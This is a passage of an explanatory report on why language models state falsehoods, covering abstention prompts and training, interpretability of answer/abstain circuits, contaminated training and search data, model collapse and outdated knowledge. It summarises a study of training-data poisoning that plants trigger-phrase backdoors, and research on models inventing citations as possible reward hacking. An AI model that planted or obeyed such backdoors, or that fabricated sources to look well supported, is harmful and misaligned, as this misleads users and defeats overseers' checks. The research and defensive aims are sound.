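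On PopQA, a test that emphasizes obscure facts, GPT-5 mini with an ordinary prompt answered 97% of the questions and got 53% of those answers wrong. Asking it to say "I don't know" when uncertain cut the share of questions it answered to 29% and the error rate among those answers to 22%, but it then gave only 47% of the right answers it was capable of. With the same instruction, a small Llama model answered only 0.2% of questions. With the payoffs and the other additions to the prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of questions, gave 81% of the right answers it was capable of, and had an error rate of 36%. A model that followed the payoffs and judged its chances correctly would have gotten less than 30% of its answers wrong. Ranking GPT-5 mini's answers by its stated confidence and keeping the same number from the top gave a slightly lower error rate of 32%, though on average across three models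 the full prompt picked out errors better.

### Requests for citations

Asking for citations may create a similar incentive, since a grader who never looks up the sources will give a fake reference as much credit as a real one. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) studies whether post-training pushes models towards inventing references. Reward hacking means scoring well on a proxy while doing worse at what the proxy is meant to measure. Here the proxy would be how well sourced an answer looks. Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before querying any model.

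The 900 questions cover US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. A third are about well-known works, a third are about real works that are rarely cited, and a third are about works that don't exist, so any citation a model gives for that last group is fabricated. The main analysis used three open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, each at four stages, making twelve models in total. The stages were: after pretraining, after fine-tuning on example answers, after training on preferences between answers, and as finally released. None of the models could search the web.

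Every model answered every question under four prompts. One was neutral, one asked for at least two citations, one said that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation, and one asked for a long answer without mentioning sources. Software looked up the citations in five databases, and a language model with web search reviewed the ones the software couldn't confirm. A response counted as fabricated if it contained at least one fake citation.

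Asking for citations raised the estimated share of fabricated responses from 34.2% to 73.7% in the post-trained models, but lowered it from 9.0% to 0.8% in the base models. Length doesn't explain the increase in the post-trained models, because the share was only 45% when they were asked for a long answer.

The rise in post-trained models is better supported than the result for base models. Base models seldom cite anything. The base version of OLMo 2 included a citation in only 5% of its responses, compared with 76% for the released version, so a low fabrication rate is weak evidence that it avoids making up sources. When Naboulsi added three more models, the base models' average fell only slightly, from 11.9% to 10.1%. Unlike the other base models, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B showed an increase, from 47.8% to 71.7%. The rise in the post-trained models stayed almost the same, at 39.8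 points, and the difference between the groups was 41.5 points.

Fabrication also rose with post-training in general. For real but rarely cited works, the estimated share of fabricated responses rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in the final ones. Naboulsi had predicted that the rise would be steepest for these works, because a correct citation exists but the model is unlikely to remember it, so a model that has learned to look well sourced should be most likely to invent one. But the rise was about as steep for well-known works. The study had only a 73% chance of detecting the predicted difference with twelve models, but an 83% chance with fifteen, and the estimated difference was slightly negative.

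Naboulsi considers reward hacking a possible but unproven explanation for fabricated citations. Some evidence for it comes from a simple preference model given only surface features, such as the number of citations and whether the author names looked plausible. It scored the final model's response above the base model's 86% of the time, but only 52% of the time when both responses had the same number of citations. A reward for citing more, without any check that the sources exist, would therefore favor models that fabricate more.

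But Naboulsi compared finished models and never changed a reward during training. The same results could arise from models simply following instructions, if a post-trained model told to cite two sources makes them up when it has none. The timing also fits reward hacking poorly. Most of the rise had already happened by the end of fine-tuning on example answers, a stage that trains the model to imitate text and uses no reward.

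These rates are approximate. In a hand-checked sample of 150 citations, the procedure caught 78% of the fakes, and 78% of the citations it marked as fake were fake. Naboulsi alone labeled the sample. The checking rules as first registered also let some fakes through unreviewed. Under those rules, the difference is 33.5 points instead of 47.8, but in the same direction.

A model without search is likely to produce references when asked for them, whether or not they are real. Telling the model that uncertainty was acceptable cut the share of responses with any citation from 68% to 32%. Models that can search also have citation problems, including dead links and real sources that don't support the claim.

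### What happens inside the model

Scores and rewards explain why a model might learn to guess. Other research examines how a trained model comes to answer or abstain. As a model reads text, each of its layers updates an internal state, which is a long list of numbers. Researchers look for features, which are directions in that state that become active for one kind of input.

Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer by default. When the model recognizes a name, a "known entity" feature turns this default off. They suggested that many hallucinations occur when the feature turns it off by mistake. For instance, a model might recognize a scientist's name and then give a date of birth it never learned.

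Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found similar features in Google's small Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then searched for features that were active almost only on one group. The best features distinguished known from unknown entities across all four types. The feature for known entities was active on "12 Angry Men", and the feature for unknown entities was active on "20 Angry Men" and "Michael Joordan".

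To test whether these features affect the model's answers, the researchers strengthened them and asked 100 questions about unknown entities. With the unknown-entity feature turned up, the 2-billion-parameter model declined to answer nearly every time. When they stopped the model from using this feature, it declined far less often. Turning up the known-entity feature had a smaller effect, but it could make the model invent facts. For example, the model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but made up an answer when the known-entity feature was turned up.

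The researchers had found the features in the base model, before any post-training, yet the same features also controlled refusals in the chat version. Post-training therefore seems to have repurposed an existing mechanism. The unknown-entity feature works partly by reducing how much later parts of the model attend to the name, which is where they would normally pick up facts about it. The effects were weaker in the two larger models tested, and the interventions were strong, at about twice the normal size of the internal state.

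Recognizing a name is only part of the decision to answer, because a question can be unanswerable even when every name in it is famous. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied how ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters choose between answering and abstaining. It used answerable questions along with questions that have no known answer, questions about passages that lack the answer, and multi-step questions with a necessary document removed.

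Just before a model writes its first word, it has a score for every word or word fragment it might write next. Nguyen and colleagues sorted these into openings of an abstention, such as "Unsure", and everything else. Their margin is

Δ = (highest score among the other openings) − (highest score among the abstention openings)

The model leans towards answering if Δ is zero or more, and towards abstaining if Δ is negative. The sign of Δ matched what the model then did 97.6% of the time.

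The margin helps distinguish questions that have an answer from those that don't. Given one answerable and one unanswerable question, the answerable one had the higher margin 81% of the time on average. But 27% of the unanswerable questions had a margin of zero or more, so the models would have answered them. That share ranged from 11% for the larger Qwen model to 41% for the smaller Gemma. The models also made the opposite mistake, abstaining on about 32% of the answerable questions.

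Because the internal state is a sum of contributions from many components, the margin is also a sum of their contributions, plus a small remainder. To find which components affect the margin most, the researchers attached a valve to each one and trained the valves to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then added pressure to open every valve and, separately, pressure to close every valve. A component that stayed open under pressure to close promotes answering, and one that stayed closed under pressure to open promotes abstaining. Typically only about 5% of components fell into either group, and together these components are called the "Commit-Abstain Circuit".

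The components that promote answering are concentrated in earlier layers, and those that promote abstaining mostly act in the last fifth or so of the model. In one unanswerable example, the abstaining components were too weak to cancel the earlier support for answering, and the margin in favour of answering ended at +3.25. Making the abstaining components up to three times stronger cut unwarranted answers from about 30% to 20%, but raised unwarranted abstentions from 32% to 42%. Even making them a thousand times stronger didn't eliminate unwarranted answers.

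These labels slightly oversimplify what the components do, however. Removing the components that "promote answering" mostly turned abstentions into answers, the opposite of what the label suggests. It also made the margin much worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. Those components seem to carry much of the information about whether an answer exists, as well as promoting answering.

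Nguyen and colleagues trained a small separate network to read the circuit and decide whether the model should answer. It made the right choice 81% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more than the models' own margins, and cut unwarranted abstentions from 32% to 13%. The same kind of network did hardly better than the margin when it read randomly chosen components, so the improvement depends on which components it reads. The gain was 6.9 points on two new sets of questions. HaMI, an existing detector that reads the model's full internal state, reached about 79%, so the practical advantage over earlier methods is small.

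The study doesn't cover wrong answers to questions that have an answer, such as what the plant at Port Ellery cost. Researchers disagree about whether models contain a usable warning signal for those errors. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don’t Know*, conclude that internal states reflect patterns of recall and not truth. If so, a model's internal states could look much the same when it produces a falsehood built from well-learned associations as when it states a fact.

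A side experiment by Naboulsi partly fits this view. A detector trained to separate true general statements from false ones did no better than chance at spotting one model's fake citations. But when a detector was trained on the citations themselves and tested on new questions, it scored the fake citation higher than the real one in 89% of pairs. So there was a signal that distinguished fake citations from real ones, but it was too narrow for a general lie detector to pick up.

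### Training models to abstain

If models guess partly because training rewards it, changing the reward should help. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. For comparison, they trained the same models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including abstaining.

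The training method samples several responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In a group with one abstention and one wrong answer, the binary reward gives both −1, so training favors neither. The three-way reward gives the abstention 0 and the wrong answer −1, so training makes abstaining more likely. If the group also contains enough right answers, the abstention's score falls below the average and abstaining becomes less likely, which should stop the model from abstaining on everything.

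The table gives averages over four question-answering tests for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. R-Tuning, an older method, samples 256 answers to each training question, relabels the questions the model never gets right with "I don't know", and fine-tunes the model on the result.

| Training | Documents supplied | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
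| R-Tuning | No | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Binary reward | No | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Three-way reward | No | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| None | Yes | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| R-Tuning | Yes | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% |
| Binary reward | Yes | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Three-way reward | Yes | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Models trained with the binary reward stopped abstaining, as the theory predicts. Compared with the binary reward, the three-way reward led to 5.7 fewer right answers and about 43 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. With documents supplied, it led to 7.8 fewer right answers and about 29 fewer wrong ones. This would be a good trade for most factual reports.

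The loss of correct answers is greater on hard questions. Without documents, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters correctly answered 7.9% of the multi-step questions in one test before training and 3.6% afterwards. Its wrong answers fell from 76.7% to 5.3%, but when it did answer, it was still wrong more often than right.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) had less success with reinforcement learning in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* They trained Qwen3-14B, a larger model, with rewards that depended on a confidence threshold in the prompt. They compared four versions of the training, varying how many responses they scored together, whether the model saw each question with one threshold or several, and whether the reward followed the stated threshold. None of the changes reliably improved the results, and their effects differed in direction between repeated runs.

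These small runs, with 504 training questions each, compared versions of abstention training with one another. In an earlier round, the researchers found that a reward with error penalties clearly beat a reward for right answers alone. It is still uncertain how to improve on the basic idea.

They also describe an obstacle for any method of this type. If every sampled response to a question attempts an answer, a larger penalty for wrong answers does not change which responses training favors. With a threshold *t*, the reward is 1 − *t* for a right answer and −*t* for a wrong one, so raising *t* lowers every reward by the same amount. The group average falls by that amount too, so each response's reward relative to the average stays the same. Training can reinforce "I don't know" only if the model sometimes says it.

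Terven and colleagues got better results by leaving the answering model unchanged and training a second copy to judge whether its answers were right. The system showed an answer only if its estimated chance of being right was above a threshold. They compared this method with a filter that needed less computation, in which they asked the original model whether its answer was true and adjusted its confidence to match past results.

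On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the selector showed answers to 30.9% of the questions and the filter to 20.2%. Of the answers shown, 14.5% were wrong with the selector and 23.0% with the filter. Both showed 4 or 5 wrong answers per 100 questions, but the selector showed about 26 right answers and the filter about 16. The original model, told the threshold but given no other help, produced about 45 right answers and 34 wrong ones. Compared with the original model, the selector showed about 87% fewer wrong answers but also about 40% fewer right ones.

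The selector did worse on NQ-Open, a set of questions it had not trained on. At thresholds of 65% and 85%, 43% of the answers it showed were marked wrong, and its average score was below zero, the score for always abstaining. The automatic grader had rejected some correct answers because they weren't on its list. After a person reviewed some of the grading, the score was still slightly negative, but too close to zero to say whether answering was better than abstaining.

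## False and machine-written text in training data and search results

Contaminated text is training or search text that contains falsehoods, planted material, withdrawn findings or unchecked machine writing. It causes errors in addition to those that arise from clean text, and these can be harder to detect because the model may give the same wrong answer every time. Even a model that answers only when it is confident can repeat a falsehood, because it may have learned the falsehood as well as it learns any fact.

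### Two routes from a web page to an answer

Suppose the €80 million figure for the Port Ellery plant began as a mistake on a contractor's website. The mistake can reach a model's answer through training. A crawler, a program that visits web pages, saves a copy of the page. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive that releases about two billion pages a month. They remove duplicates, filter out unwanted pages and score the rest for quality. These steps can remove spam and broken text, but a well-written page with one wrong number will usually pass. Pretraining on the page then makes the model slightly more likely to complete a sentence about the plant's cost with "€80 million". This hardly matters if many other pages give the right figure, but the model may learn the mistake if other sites copy it or no other page mentions the cost.

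DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) traces real propaganda from websites through Common Crawl into a language model. DFRLab, a group at the Atlantic Council that studies influence operations, tested Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model without post-training. The researchers gave the model the opening of a known article and checked whether it produced the rest. Common Crawl had archived one article by the Russian state broadcaster RT, about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine, at least 17 times in 2023. The model reproduced it almost word for word. But the researchers couldn't get it to reproduce anything from a site called Reliable Russian News, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of that site's pages. For articles from Glassbridge, a pro-Chinese network, Common Crawl had saved only empty pages, because the text loads only when a browser runs the page's scripts.

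A page in the archive may therefore never reach a model. The test is limited, though, because a model that can recite an article won't necessarily repeat its claims in answers, and a model can learn from text that it can't recite.

False text can also reach a model's answer through retrieval, which is much more direct. If a search returns the contractor's page, the model can repeat the €80 million figure even if it learned nothing about Port Ellery in training. This kind of error is also easier to prevent, because a search provider can block the page, whereas a falsehood in the model's parameters stays there until further training changes it.

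### Common misconceptions

If people often write something false, a model that predicts text well should often write it too. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, called such answers imitative falsehoods and wrote 817 questions to provoke them. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck, while the smallest only repeated that you smash a mirror.

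The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. The gap was wider for answers that were both true and informative, because "No comment" counted as truthful. Only 21% of the model's answers met both criteria, compared with 87% of the person's. Larger models tended to be less truthful. The largest model in one family was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size, as one would expect if larger models were better at imitating people.

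These scores are now mainly of historical interest. Lin and colleagues kept 437 of the questions after removing others that GPT-3 consistently got right, so the test was deliberately hard for that model. Most of the models also had little or no post-training, and newer ones added in an appendix already did better. The result on size is therefore not a good guide to current assistants. Some of the tendency to follow familiar text remains, as the errors on altered puzzles in Humanity's First Exam show.

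Models can also make a misconception more persuasive when they repeat it. The review *Generative AI and health misinformation* notes that models often add a scientific-sounding explanation to a health myth. Such an explanation would also make the myth seem less out of place in a report.

### Planted text

People can also write false text specifically for models to learn. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be impractical for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attack's success depends on the number of planted documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the training data.

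Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the training text. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that would make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase but behave normally otherwise. A hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every model size. They made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. In smaller experiments, the number of planted examples was also the main factor in the success of a backdoor that switched the model from English to German, and of backdoors added during fine-tuning. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

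DFRLab reads this study loosely when it cites it as evidence that 250 documents can compromise the answers of very large models. The trigger phrase has no meaning elsewhere in the training text, so no other documents contradict the planted ones. Thousands of pages would contradict a planted claim about a famous person, and the study doesn't show how many documents it would take to outweigh them. For an obscure fact, there may be almost no contradicting pages, so a few planted ones might be enough. This is plausible given how models learn rare facts, but Souly and colleagues didn't test it.

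Medical misinformation is closer to the problem of false statements in reports. *Generative AI and health misinformation* reports that Alber and colleagues demonstrated that medical language models are vulnerable to text planted in their training data. In both experiments, researchers contaminated the training data themselves, so the results show that such attacks are possible but not how often they have succeeded against deployed models.

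### State media in training data

Governments can influence models without targeting them, by controlling much of what people publish in a language. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched CulturaX, an open collection of training text, for Chinese state-coordinated media. They found matches in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

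The researchers then continued pretraining the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on state-coordinated articles. After as few as 6,400 documents, the new model gave a more pro-government answer than the original nearly 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. Llama 2 had seen little Chinese text before, so the same number of documents would probably have less effect on a model that had seen a lot.

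For commercial models, the researchers could only compare answers. Nine people who didn't know the language of each prompt rated the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favorable to China than the answer to the English prompt in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models prompted in the local language were more favorable to the government where the press was less free. The pattern persisted when the team repeated the audits with newer models.

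This is the best evidence that contaminated training text affects deployed models, because the experiment demonstrates a cause and the audits show the expected pattern. The evidence is still indirect for the commercial models, since Chinese and English text differ in many other ways. A favorable answer also isn't necessarily false, because a report on a government could contain only accurate sentences and still be slanted by what it leaves out.

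### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites that published some 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people read them (The Decoder reported fewer than 1,000 daily visitors to one of the sites), which is partly why researchers suspect that the articles are meant for machines. They call this tactic "LLM grooming", after large language models.

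NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested ten chatbots in early 2025 on 15 false stories from the network. About 33% of responses repeated the falsehood, 48% debunked it, and the rest were inconclusive. For each story, the testers asked a neutral question, a leading question that assumed the story was true, and a question of the kind a propagandist might ask. Critics objected that such prompts are designed to provoke falsehoods. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* replies that some real users have an agenda. That is a fair defense of the test, but the 33% figure doesn't estimate how often an ordinary user would see these falsehoods.

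*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, offers a different explanation: data voids, which are topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing, so a search returns whatever else exists. In April 2025, the researchers gave four chatbots 13 prompts, each four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 responses, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site.

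All 34 responses with Pravda citations came from ten narrow prompts, five of them taken from NewsGuard. The three prompts about widely debunked claims produced none. The researchers argue that data voids explain the results better than grooming does, because successful grooming would have produced citations across all types of prompt.

The evidence counts against the idea that Pravda has corrupted chatbots' answers in general. It is weaker evidence against deliberate manipulation, because anyone who invents an event creates a topic that no reliable outlet has covered. An article in Lawfare therefore treats data voids and deliberate seeding as two parts of the same problem. The number of citations can't establish what the network's owners intended, but it does suggest where their articles reach chatbots' answers.

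The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested models on claims chosen because Kremlin-aligned sites promote them and mainstream outlets barely cover them. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral Large in 71%. These figures include answers that attributed the claim to someone. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, or about 20% of all its answers. Mistral did so in 48%, or about 34% of all its answers.

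One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says never happened. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defense ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral, asked eight times, sometimes found no evidence for the claim and sometimes stated it as fact. For a reader of a report, how an answer presents the claim matters more than whether the claim appears.

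Other recent tests found lower rates. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda. They did surprisingly well* (2026) describes an experiment with NewsGuard on 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran. Six chatbots with web access answered a neutral and a leading question about each narrative, and they fully debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. For instance, the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and every chatbot rejected the premise.

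NPR also compared chatbots with ordinary search results, which most audits do not do. It counted a search as a failure if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the false narrative. Chatbots failed to challenge the narratives less often than the search links did, but the AI summaries at the top of search pages failed more often than the links. Google's summaries debunked most of the narratives, while Bing's failed to debunk most of the ones they addressed.

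The British think tank Demos studied claims by a sanctioned Russian organization, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one in six of 3,000 language model answers supported or amplified the claims, 31% used them without naming their source, and 52% refuted them.

*Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) summarizes the largest and most reassuring audit. Greene and Shapiro's study, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, put 6,000 automatically generated questions to five leading models. Fewer than 10% of answers aligned with Kremlin narratives even when the question came from the propaganda itself, and the rate was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. When the models presented the Kremlin's perspective, they questioned it more than half the time.

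| Test | Questions | Responses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, early 2025 | 15 Pravda stories, including leading and hostile prompts | 450 | 33% repeated the claim |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | 13 prompts on Kremlin-linked claims | 416 | 5% supported the claim |
| NPR, July 2026 | 15 state-backed narratives, neutral and leading | 180 | about 25% muddled or failed |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims by one Russian organization | 3,000 | about 17% supported the claim |
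| GDI, October 2026 | Topics with little mainstream coverage | 256 | 20% (Claude) and 34% (Mistral) stated the claim as true |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | 6,000 generated from propaganda and news | nearly 90,000 | under 10% aligned with the narrative |

Sample size explains only part of the gap between Greene and Shapiro's results and earlier work, which they say overstated the problem mainly because it was too small. GDI deliberately asked about topics where chatbots are weakest, and a larger sample would only have measured the same thing more precisely. Both results can therefore be right. A report on the war as a whole would probably contain little Kremlin propaganda, but one on a single village would be at much greater risk. A working paper by the researcher Morgan Wack, which NPR cites, supports this reading. It found that AI tools are wrong more often when questionable sources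 are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

Almost all of this evidence concerns search. DFRLab couldn't check whether the Llama model it tested had memorized Pravda articles, because most of them appeared after December 2023, when the model's training data ends. However, the number of English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl rose from 37 in November 2024 to about 40,000 a year later, and DFRLab predicts that this will skew future models.

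The figures also depend on how often chatbots decline to answer. In NewsGuard's general audits of false claims in the news, the share of responses repeating a falsehood rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later, while refusals fell from 31% to zero, as The Decoder reported. Among only the questions that chatbots answered, the share rose from 26% to 35%, so about half of the overall increase could have come from answering questions they used to refuse. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) points to this change and to the addition of web search, which made chatbots more accurate on some prompts but exposed them to more falsehoods. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots in January on a different set of claims and found a rate of just over 28%.

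### Retracted papers and corrupted science

Quality filters rate scientific text as reliable, and it usually is, but its errors are hard to remove once they spread. For example, the nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" appeared in over two dozen published papers. Abel (2025), in *How "Vegetative Electron Microscopy" Ended Up In Our AI*, attributes it to a bad scan and a bad translation. The scanning software apparently joined words from neighboring columns of an old article, and the Persian words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. The phrase has since contaminated deployed language models, which have repeated it. This contamination is harmless because a specialist would notice the error at once.

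A plausible result from a retracted paper would be harder to spot. When a journal withdraws a paper, it publishes a notice and marks its own copy, but copies on other websites and later papers that cite the result may stay unchanged. Training data or search results could then include the full argument many times and the retraction once, in a separate document that doesn't restate what was wrong.

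Famous retracted papers are probably the least likely to mislead a model. So many people have written about the retracted 1998 paper linking the MMR vaccine to autism that a model's training data will contain far more criticism of it than support. For an obscure paper on a drug's side effects, the retraction notice may be the only criticism. The problem resembles a data void, except that the only available source once passed peer review. A search doesn't necessarily solve the problem, since it might return a copy that isn't marked as retracted.

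### Model collapse

Some contaminated text comes from language models themselves. In *Nature* in 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described a possible long-run effect, which they called model collapse. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained the next one on its output, and repeated this for several generations. The models lost rare material first and eventually wrote repetitive nonsense.

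Rare cases can vanish even if every model learns perfectly. Imagine 100,000 medical case reports, and suppose a model learns exactly how often each disease appears. It writes 100,000 new reports by random sampling, and the next model trains only on those. If a disease appears in *k* of the original reports, the chance that it appears in none of the new ones is

(1 − *k*/100,000)^100,000 ≈ e^(−*k*)

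A disease with a single report has a 37% chance of vanishing by the first generation. Once a disease is gone, no later model can bring it back. The chance that a disease with one initial report has vanished by generation *n* is *q*(*n*), where *q*(0) = 0 and *q*(*n* + 1) = e^(*q*(*n*) − 1). With *k* initial reports, the chance is *q*(*n*)^*k*.

| Original reports | Vanished after 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 |
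|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | almost 0% | almost 0% | almost 0% |

If 100 diseases start with one report each, only about 16 are left after ten generations, averaging about six reports each. The total number of reports on rare diseases has barely changed, so someone who checked only the total wouldn't notice the loss.

The example depends on each generation's text replacing the last. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that, in practice, old text remains available when new text arrives. They found that models trained on the original data plus all the later synthetic data did not collapse. They also proved that, for a simple statistical model trained this way, the error stays below a fixed limit however many generations follow.

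The case reports show why. If each new batch joins the pool, the original reports never disappear, and each batch's random errors make up a shrinking part of the whole. Consider a disease with *k* reports per 100,000. After *n* generations of replacement, the variance of that number is *kn*, which grows without limit. With accumulation, it is

*k* × (1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/(*n* + 1)²)

which never exceeds about 0.65*k*. For a disease with ten reports, the standard deviation after ten generations is 10 with replacement and only 2.4 with accumulation.

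Accumulation controls this random drift, but it doesn't correct errors that all point the same way. The proof is therefore reassuring about collapse but not about ordinary falsehoods. If every model wrongly writes that the Port Ellery plant cost €80 million, each batch adds more copies of the mistake, and after ten batches, each as large as the original text, the original makes up only an eleventh of the pool.

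Model collapse has so far been shown only in experiments. Deployed models have become more accurate on tests of factual recall while machine-written text has spread across the web. However, developers also select their data carefully, and such tests could miss a gradual loss of very rare material.

### How much of the web is machine-written

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated that in August 2026 about 24% of crawlable pages contained text generated or edited by AI. The share was close to zero before 2022. It rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

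The researchers sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl releases and ran two programs that detect machine-written text. Such detectors sometimes mistake human writing for machine writing and vice versa, so the researchers used labeled texts and pages from before 2022 to estimate the error rates, then corrected for them. The result still depends on how well the detectors recognize text from newer models.

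Measurements of new pages give much higher figures. A 2025 study by the search-marketing company Ahrefs, cited in *DeGenTWeb* (2026), says in its title that 74% of new pages include AI content. Visokay and colleagues measured all the pages in each crawl, including old ones, which is closer to what a developer collects for training.

Machine writing is most common on sites that few others link to. It appears on 27.5% of pages among the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses and local organizations, compared with 11.6% among the most connected. Government and university sites also have less of it than commercial ones. This helps with questions about well-known subjects, which large sites cover. But obscure local facts often appear only on small sites, so the questions that models already answer worst may also depend on the part of the web with the most machine writing.

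None of these figures measures how much of the text is false. A business owner, for example, may have used a model only to correct the grammar of an accurate page. The danger is that nobody checked the text, and that ten pages that seem to confirm a claim independently may all repeat the same model's mistake.

### Filtering and source labels

Developers can keep known bad sources out of the training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers excluded domains sanctioned under EU law, including the Pravda network, from the data for every language. They also filtered Russian-language text by topic, reasoning that Russian law suppresses other views on certain subjects. A domain filter takes little compute and is easy to inspect. Filtering by topic catches propaganda on unlisted sites, but can also remove accurate text and leave the model with less information about the subject.

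Blocking sites in search has had mixed results. The Decoder reported that Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025 and then began citing the network's posts on VK, a Russian social network. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. Without the list, 30 of 34 answers drew on those sites, and with it only one did. But 13 answers agreed with the claim when Claude had the list, compared with 10 when it didn't. The sample is too small to rule out a benefit, but blocking certain sites doesn't keep out a claim that other sites have copied.

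Training on clean data weakened one of the backdoors in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, so DFRLab seems too pessimistic when it argues that only a complete retraining can fix a model once harmful text is in its parameters. Adding accurate text may also help. NPR reports that Wack and other researchers found that fact-checking articles in the training data can greatly improve models' answers. Adding these articles has an advantage over deleting false claims, because the model learns both that a claim exists and that it is false.

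A source label leaves the text in place and tells the model or the reader who published it. In search, the label could note that a site belongs to a state broadcaster or warn that reliable coverage is scarce. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* recommends that search engines pass such warnings on to chatbots. In that study, only one of the 30 responses that cited Pravda without supporting its claims explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation, and a third of them presented the sites as one side of "conflicting reports".

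Labels help only if the model uses them in the right place. In NPR's test, Meta AI credited a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, but the source was a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. A label attached to the real *Le Point* would have made this answer look more trustworthy.

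## Out-of-date knowledge

A 2024 page naming Ana Ruiz as director of the Port Ellery plant was correct until she left, so filters for false or low-quality text are unlikely to remove it.

*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts outdated answers about officeholders by whether they were correct at the model's training cutoff. If a model trained on data up to 2022 gives Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024, its answer was correct at the cutoff, and only newer information could correct it. But models also give the names of people who had already left office by the cutoff, even though the training text may well have included their successors.

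### Stated and effective cutoffs

Developers usually publish a single cutoff date for each model. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) showed that this date can be years later than the model's effective cutoff for a given source, which is the date of the version the model matches best. They measured each model's perplexity on monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from 2016 to 2023. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts a text better, so the month with the lowest perplexity is the effective cutoff.

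RedPajama, an open model, was trained on data that included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but its effective cutoff for Wikipedia was around mid-2019. Over 80% of the Wikipedia text in its training data came from versions before 2023. A snapshot of the web contains many pages that copied Wikipedia years earlier, and the software that removes duplicates often misses copies with tiny differences, such as in spacing or citation numbers.

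Removing duplicates can also make a model's knowledge older. The Pile, another open dataset, deliberately included its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, and models trained on it had effective cutoffs close to that month. Deduplicating the dataset removed the extra copies and moved the effective cutoff earlier. For *New York Times* articles, which don't change from month to month as Wikipedia pages do, the effective cutoffs matched the end of the web data.

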